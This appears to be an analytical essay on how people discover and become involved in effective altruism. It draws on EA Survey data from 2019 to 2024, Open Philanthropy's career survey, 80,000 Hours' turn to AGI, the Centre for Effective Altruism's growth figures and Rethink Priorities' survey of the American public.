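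Highly engaged people ticked about 3.5 factors on average, and less engaged people about 2.3, a ratio of about 1.5. A factor therefore stands out only if the highly engaged were more than about 1.5 times as likely to name it. The two conferences exceed that ratio by a wide margin, and personal contact, groups, books and the Forum also exceed it. Podcasts and 80,000 Hours don't, although a larger share of the highly engaged than of the less engaged named them.

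Personal contact seems to play a different part for highly engaged and less engaged respondents. Among the highly engaged, 60.9% called it important but only 19.9% had first heard of EA that way, so at least 41% must have first heard of EA some other way and then had personal contact that mattered to them. Among the less engaged, that minimum is only 11%.

The pattern is fairly stable. Highly engaged people also named personal contact, groups and the conferences more often in 2019, 2020 and 2022, and less engaged people named Slate Star Codex more often in 2019 and 2022. But 80,000 Hours went from being named more often by the less engaged in 2019 to being named more often by the highly engaged in 2024.

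In 2024, respondents also answered a separate question about what had most helped them to have a positive impact in the last 12 months, so their answers depended less on distant memories. Highly engaged respondents again chose personal contact far more often than less engaged respondents did (60.9% against 17.9%), while the less engaged again chose GiveWell more often (29.3% against 11.3%).

### Is the result circular?

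A reader of the 2022 results objected that if the definition of high engagement includes going to EA Global, it is no surprise that highly engaged people say EA Global was important. The survey team at Rethink Priorities had already said, when it introduced the engagement scale in 2019, that the scale's examples had probably created some bias, since someone living near London or San Francisco could get to an EA Global more easily than an equally committed person elsewhere.

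In its reply under *EA Survey 2022*, the team pointed out that attending a conference is different from finding it important, and the scale mentions only attendance. Attendance and high engagement are also less closely linked than the objection implies. In the 2020 data, around 45% of highly engaged respondents had never been to an EA Global, and 31.6% of those who had been to one were not highly engaged.

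The team also looked at factors that the scale treats differently. The scale doesn't mention personal contact, which still shows one of the largest gaps. It gives attending a local group as an example of level 3, which counts as low engagement, so the wording should have reduced the gap for groups. More people had read an EA book than had been to a group, yet highly engaged people named groups more often.

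Finally, the team replaced the engagement scale with a count of the EA-related activities each person had done. People with high counts were more likely to call EA Global important, by almost exactly the same margin as people who were high on the scale.

This is a good answer to the objection that the wording produced the result, though it is a little weaker for groups than the team suggested, because levels 4 and 5 do mention organising a meetup and leading a group. Different wording would not solve the bigger problem, which is that the figures fit equally well with conferences and friendships drawing people in and with committed people going to more conferences and making more friends. EA Global selects its attendees partly for how involved they already are, and people who work in EA will meet others who do.

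### Open Philanthropy's survey of 217 people

The funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, started with people whose careers it thought especially valuable and asked how they had got there. Eli Rose and Claire Zabel ran the survey in autumn 2020, and Rose describes it in *Introduction & Takeaways*. It covered people who were doing longtermist work or might do so. Longtermists give great weight to the far future. Most of the people surveyed were working on risks from advanced AI, on biosecurity or on building the EA community.

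Advisers in each field suggested names. As a rough test, Open Philanthropy told them to think of people they would keep in the field even if it meant giving up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation. It invited 242 people and paid the 217 who took part $200 each for what was probably about three hours of work. A few advisers then gave each respondent a weight based on the expected value of their career, so that someone with a weight of 100 counted as much as two people with 50. Rose stressed how uncertain these guesses were.

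Open Philanthropy's respondents were much more engaged than those in the EA Survey, and 44% had been undergraduates at one of 15 top universities, compared with about 15% in the 2019 EA Survey. Yet they had first heard of EA in much the same ways. Personal contact was the most common source in both surveys. The clearest difference was that podcasts accounted for only 2% of first contacts among its respondents, compared with about 7% in the 2020 EA Survey. Open Philanthropy thought this was probably because few of its respondents had arrived recently enough to be part of the podcast boom.

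The questions about what had mattered later came in two parts. Respondents first listed, without being given options, the four things that had most increased their expected positive impact. They then rated 34 organisations, writings and meeting places, and the analysts converted the ratings to points, from +10 for "helped a lot" to −10 for "hindered a lot".

Among the 34, organisations received 60–70% of the credit, writings 20–30%, and groups and other discussion platforms 10–20%. When the analysts used the open-ended lists and added people respondents had dealt with directly, the split was roughly 40% for organisations, 30% for individuals, 15% for writings and 10% for groups and platforms. Those that scored highest across several measures included 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, and the works of Peter Singer, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher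 Nick Bostrom.

Respondents to Open Philanthropy's survey gave different answers when shown a list of possible influences. Groups ranked first, or tied for first with 80,000 Hours, when respondents named influences without prompts, but fourth or seventh when they chose from the list. Open Philanthropy ranked 13th or 15th without prompts and first or second with them. It advised readers to more or less ignore its high ranking, since respondents knew who was running the survey and may have been crediting it for funding other items. The EA Survey's involvement question also uses a list, so it may undercount groups and favour names that people recognise and like.

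Respondents mentioned 66 groups, but Open Philanthropy calculated that those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard earned 44% of the points, or 53% with the career weights. These groups were older than many others, so they had had more time to influence people. A fair number of respondents had founded or run the groups they credited, and some said that doing so was what had affected them.

Rose and Zabel had thought it plausible that a few community-building efforts would be over 100 times as influential as the rest. The highest-scoring of the 34 efforts earned about 40 times as many points as the lowest, and none received more than 10% of the total. This makes it less likely that one or two efforts had far more influence than all the others. The points don't show which efforts are the best value, because they don't account for cost and the organisers listed only efforts they already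 expected to matter.

A bigger limitation is that nearly everyone in the sample had stayed involved. Someone who went to a university group, disliked it and never came back wouldn't have received an invitation, so the survey can't show how many people each source put off altogether. It did record some milder negative reactions, which were more common towards organisations and writings associated with the rationalist community around LessWrong.

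The survey was meant to help Open Philanthropy decide which projects to fund to support such people and increase their number. Rose described the results as one input among many and announced no change in grantmaking policy. The team ran a similar survey in 2023, again partly to evaluate its own grants, according to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*.

Others have since used this kind of evidence to argue for more outreach. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites a Coefficient Giving survey of several hundred people in AI safety, over 60% of whom named a specific field-building project as one of the most important factors in choosing their path. This is good evidence that such projects often feature in the careers of people who stayed. Estimating how many careers a new project would produce also requires data on participants who went into other fields.

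## 2024 to 2026: The latest results and decisions about outreach

In the 2024 survey, personal contact was again the most common way respondents first heard of effective altruism, followed by 80,000 Hours. Rethink Priorities published the results in March 2025, and they remain the latest available on how people get involved.

| First heard of EA from | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal contact | 22.6% | 17.9% |
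| 80,000 Hours | 13.5% | 15.8% |
| Book, article or blog post | 13.1% | 12.7% |
| Astral Codex Ten | 4.4% | 8.4% |
| Local or university group | about 8% | about 8% |

Astral Codex Ten's share nearly doubled, but this may reflect who took the survey more than how people discover EA. Without the respondents who reached the survey through the blog, its share is 4.6%, almost the same as in 2022.

The rise for 80,000 Hours looks more reliable because it is strongest among newcomers. In the newest cohort, 24.6% first heard of EA there, the highest share of any cohort. The 2024 wave is also the first that could show the full effect of the money 80,000 Hours spent on marketing in 2022. However, the 24.6% figure may fall in the next survey, as the 2018 cohort's figure did.

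The share of people citing podcasts was highest among those who got involved between 2015 and 2022, and has dropped since. Books, articles and blog posts accounted for 9% of the newest cohort, compared with 12.7% of the whole sample.

### Differences by gender and ethnicity

Women were more likely than men to have first heard of EA from someone they knew, and less likely to have found it through a blog, forum or podcast. Ethnic groups differed most in the share who first heard of EA through 80,000 Hours.

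| First heard of EA from, 2024 | Women | Men | Non-White | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal contact | 25.5% | 15.2% | – | – |
| 80,000 Hours | 19.5% | 14.3% | 22.4% | 13.4% |
| Local or university group | 11.4% | 7.2% | 11.6% | 7.5% |
| Podcast | 4.4% | 8.3% | 2.9% | 8.6% |
| Astral Codex Ten | 3.4% | 9.9% | – | – |
| LessWrong | 3.6% | 7.7% | – | – |
| GiveWell | 2.3% | 4.9% | 1.3% | 5.0% |

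A dash means the survey team reported no clear difference. Too few respondents were non-binary or described their gender another way for most comparisons to be informative.

Answers to the involvement question followed a similar pattern. Personal contact was important to 52.2% of women and 43.3% of men, and LessWrong to 11.3% of women and 23.7% of men. Non-White respondents named the EA Forum (25.4% against 16.1%) and EA Virtual Programs (12% against 5.8%) more often than White respondents, who more often named books and GiveWell. These figures do not account for when people joined. If non-White respondents are newer on average, that would explain part of why a higher share of them named 80,000 Hours.

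Blogs and podcasts with mostly male audiences explain only a little of EA's gender imbalance. Rethink Priorities found in 2019 that women were a minority of the recruits from almost every route. The 2024 percentages are consistent with this, and imply that women made up a little over a quarter of the sample and only about two in five of those who came through a personal contact.

### How much recruitment comes from outreach?

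To estimate how many people had discovered EA because somebody was promoting it, the survey team read 1,196 written answers and sorted them into three categories:

- **Active outreach (31.2%)** covers deliberate efforts to promote EA directly, such as an advertisement, an EA group's stall, or a podcast interview with a prominent member.
- **Passive outreach (24%)** covers material that effective altruists made but that people found for themselves, for example by searching for "effective careers" and landing on an EA website.
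- **Neither (44.8%)** covers everything else, such as hearing about EA from a friend or reading about it in an ordinary newspaper.

The boundaries between these categories are blurry. Someone may find a book on their own in a shop that stocks it only because of a publicity campaign. A friend may send a link to 80,000 Hours, which involves both a personal contact and an organisation's website. The team counted friends' recommendations as neither kind of outreach, although members who tell their friends about EA might reasonably disagree.

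Many of the friends who told others about EA must have discovered it through outreach themselves. If all outreach stopped, there would eventually be fewer recommendations from friends too, so the 44.8% is not the share of recruitment that would remain.

One reader thought active outreach seemed to produce more engaged members, which was surprising because people who go looking for EA ought to be keener. David Moss checked and found no strong relationship. He suggested that two effects may work against each other: groups recruit people who weren't looking for EA but then give them a lot of contact with it, while a book attracts people who are already interested but gives them less.

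### How fast did EA's leaders want it to grow?

Rethink Priorities said the 2024 results mattered for recruitment because leaders of EA organisations seemed to want rapid growth. It cited a survey of 25 people at the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for people who work on building the EA community. Rethink Priorities told them that the main EA websites had received about 19 million unique visitors in total and asked how many more would be ideal in 2025. The median answer was 20 million, which would double the all-time total in one year. For newsletters, the median answer was 500,000 new active subscribers, on top of an existing 550,000.

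These answers are a weak basis for a target. They ranged from about 3 million to 4 billion for visitors and from 50,000 to 1 billion for subscribers. Respondents had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and some later said they felt rushed. Rethink Priorities also warned that some might have mistaken the 19 million for a yearly figure, and that an ideal number isn't necessarily one anybody should try to reach.

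The respondents also valued committed members far more than readers. They estimated how many people would need to hear about EA through something like a long article to match the value of 1,000 new, highly engaged members, ignoring any readers who later became highly engaged themselves. The median answer was one million, or 1,000 readers per member. (The published report gives 10,000, apparently by mistake.) On that view, doubling website visitors would be valuable mainly because of the few who become deeply involved.

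### 80,000 Hours turns to AI

In the month the survey results came out, 80,000 Hours, the organisation that respondents most often credited with getting them involved, announced that it would do less to build the EA community. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, it said it would concentrate on helping people work on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work. Its staff thought AGI was plausible by 2030 and that there was still time to influence how it went.

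80,000 Hours planned to keep its existing articles and podcasts online, though it might promote those unrelated to AI less prominently. It would do little or no new research on careers outside AI. Its job board would still list such jobs, but with a higher bar for inclusion. It still planned to publish its general career guide as a book.

The leaders surveyed in 2024 had leaned slightly against promoting AI safety more than other EA ideas. But they agreed that most AI outreach should not present EA ideas, so the new strategy only partly conflicted with their views.

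In a comment on the 2024 survey results, Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours guessed that the organisation's contribution to EA's growth would fall at least slightly. University groups might hesitate to recommend 80,000 Hours to members who weren't interested in AI, and its articles might sometimes link to the AI safety community instead of to EA. But it still planned to explain its concerns using EA ideas, tell its newsletter readers about EA conferences and introduce the people it advised to others in the community. Its new focus on AI might also attract people interested in AI who would have ignored the old site. Koehler said that growing EA had never been one of the organisation's targets, only a side effect of helping people find high-impact careers.

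Moss also predicted that the number of people who first heard of EA from 80,000 Hours would drop by less than 30% by the next survey, because about half of the people who had discovered EA through 80,000 Hours had done so passively. Someone who searches for "ethical career" could still find the site after it stopped promoting EA. By contrast, if everyone stopped running EA groups, the number of people discovering EA through groups would soon fall to almost zero.

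A Forum user called titotal wasn't reassured, and worried that someone searching for an ethical career in two years' time might find the site, see that almost every recent article, podcast and job is about AI, and conclude that EA is mostly about AI too. A person who would have been excellent at an animal charity would then leave. titotal thought AI safety might lose people as well, since many of those who now work on it first came to EA because of malaria nets and were persuaded about AI later.

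Moss agreed that this would eventually happen as the older articles went out of date, but wasn't sure it would matter much within two years. He also supported titotal's second point with earlier analyses, in which about 60% of longtermists had previously prioritised a different cause.

Titotal's objection exposes a gap in the argument from passive discovery. The survey shows how people arrived at a website that covered many causes, but not how many would have stayed on one mainly about AI. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect that people will keep visiting the site, but weaker reason to expect that they will discover EA there.

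Even so, a 30% fall would be a manageable loss for EA as a whole. If 80,000 Hours brings in 24.6% of newcomers, losing 30% of those would reduce the total by about 7%. This estimate leaves out the much larger number of people who first hear of EA elsewhere and get more involved because of 80,000 Hours.

Moss's prediction will be hard to test. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of respondents who had first heard of EA from 80,000 Hours fell from roughly 470 to 330, about 30%, because fewer people took the survey. A fair test would need to compare shares of respondents rather than numbers, preferably among newcomers, and allow for how heavily 80,000 Hours promotes the next survey, a problem Moss raised.

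### The Centre for Effective Altruism's push for growth

The Centre for Effective Altruism moved in the opposite direction. It had deliberately given growth a low priority in 2024, but its strategy for 2025 and 2026 promised the first concerted effort to grow EA since the collapse of FTX. To track progress, its staff built a model that counts the people who use its programmes each year at several levels of involvement. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA is growing again*, from February 2026, gives these results:

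| Level | Example of what counts | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring EA | viewing at least three pages of EffectiveAltruism.org | 47,000 | 58,000 |
| Actively involved | attending an EAGx conference | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Committing to impact | attending an EA Global | 3,900 | 4,900 |
| Actualizing impact | holding a high-impact job after recently using the Centre's programmes | about 2,250 | about 2,700 |

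The growth of 20–25% at every level was well above the Centre's targets of 7.5–10%, and its spending rose by only 0.4% on a like-for-like basis. These figures count people who used the Centre's programmes, so EA itself may have grown at a different rate. They include people who have been in EA for ten years and attended a conference in 2025, and they leave out anyone who never uses the programmes.

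Much of the growth at the first level seems to come from the Centre's redesigned website. The number of visitors who viewed three or more pages rose by about 9,200, while the whole level grew by 11,000. The number of people who logged in to the EA Forum barely changed, at about 11,400.

The Centre aimed to grow by 10–15% in 2026, less than it had in 2025, so that staff could prepare for faster growth from 2027. Even its 2025 growth was far below the doubling that the median leader had called ideal.

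Over the year, attendance at introductory events in the Centre's pilot programme for selected universities rose from 205 to 638, and the number of highly engaged members rose from 36 to 84. In its larger support programme for groups, the number of highly engaged members rose from about 200 to 275. Some of this growth came from adding groups to the programmes.

But the growth project took staff away from groups. In *Growing requires growth*, Jessica McCurdy, who had run the Groups team before taking charge of the Centre's growth work, recalled using much of that team's capacity to build the growth model, and said "the Groups team suffered" as a result. She still thought the trade-off was right.

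The EA Survey gives groups little guidance on what to do. An organiser from EA Estonia estimated that over 80% of its members had found EA or become involved through its introductory courses, and asked why the survey had no option for courses run by groups. Moss replied that most people who come through such courses choose "EA group". Of the 111 people who chose it and added a comment in 2024, only nine mentioned a fellowship, the usual name for these courses. The courses may rarely be people's first contact with EA, or few people may bother to mention them.

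### Which decisions used the survey?

In its growth report, the Centre justifies its investment in conferences and university groups by the good that people do through their careers and donations, and by the signal that a growing community sends to the outside world. The report doesn't cite the EA Survey, although highly engaged respondents often name both conferences and university groups. The Centre based its 2025 targets mostly on what it thought its existing programmes could achieve.

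80,000 Hours didn't base its decision on the survey either. Its reasons were about AI, and it went ahead even though the survey suggested that EA had a lot to lose. Koehler did mention that 80,000 Hours sometimes uses its contribution to EA's growth as a rough measure of its overall impact, partly because data on it is available.

The clearest documented use of the survey is in a talk, *Rekindling the Fire*, in which McCurdy made the case for working on EA groups and quoted the 2022 finding that 36.8% of respondents considered groups important for getting involved. The talk doesn't show that the survey changed a budget.

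Other research by Rethink Priorities has been used more directly. The organisation reported in 2025 that its models of how movements grow were informing the Centre for Effective Altruism's strategy for local groups, although the Centre's own growth report describes only the model that the Centre's staff built. The Centre's *Building sustainable momentum* relied on a Rethink Priorities survey of the American public, not the EA Survey, to argue that EA's reputation had stabilised. A commenter on another report from that survey had shifted some resources towards raising awareness, because data suggested that too few people were hearing of their group.

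### Why a survey of members can't show who joins

Organisations planning outreach want to know how many of the people who hear about EA go on to get involved. They can't learn this from the EA Survey, because it includes almost none of those who lost interest.

Suppose an advertisement reaches a million people and 100 of them join, while a talk reaches 1,000 people and 50 join. In the EA Survey, the advertisement would look twice as important as the talk, although people who heard the talk were 500 times as likely to join.

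Pulse, Rethink Priorities' survey of the American public, helps fill this gap. *Wave 2 of Pulse* (Elsey and Moss, 2025) reports the answers of about 5,600 US adults, weighted to match the population. Twelve percent said they had heard of effective altruism, but 8% said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had made up. So the researchers asked people who said they understood EA to explain it. Based on these explanations, 1–2% of adults really knew of EA by a lenient standard, and about 1% by a strict one.

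Even if only 1% of American adults know what EA is, that is more than 2.5 million people. The 2024 EA Survey had 2,078 respondents, who would be fewer than one in a thousand of that group even if they all lived in the United States. The survey misses many participants, but a community with ten times as many people would still make up less than 1% of the Americans who know what EA is.

Most respondents viewed EA positively, so people's opinions don't explain why so few join. Approving of an idea takes much less effort than changing career for it. Of those who already knew of EA, 65–70% had a positive view of it. Among those who didn't, 57% responded positively to a short description and 7% negatively.

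In Pulse, men were two to three times as likely as women to know of EA, which is close to the ratio of men to women among EA Survey respondents. Women who hadn't heard of EA liked the description slightly more than average, as did Black and Hispanic respondents. This suggests that much of EA's gender imbalance arises before people have a chance to decide whether to join. The evidence is limited, since the 1–2% of the Pulse sample who knew of EA amounts to roughly 55 to 110 people. Elsey and Moss also cautioned that women and Black and Hispanic respondents might like other charitable movements even more.

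Pulse can't show which kind of outreach works best, because its awareness figures aren't broken down by how people heard of EA. Comparing kinds of outreach would require counting everyone each advertisement, talk or podcast reached and recording who later got involved.

It also cannot show the effect of the heavy press coverage of EA in autumn 2026, since its interviews ended in April 2025. No published survey has yet measured that effect. Few respondents to the EA Survey mentioned earlier coverage. In 2024, besides the three people who had come through coverage of Bankman-Fried, another three named a *New Yorker* profile of MacAskill. The next EA Survey might pick up any people the recent coverage brought in, among newcomers who name an article, but only a survey of the public would pick up people it put off.
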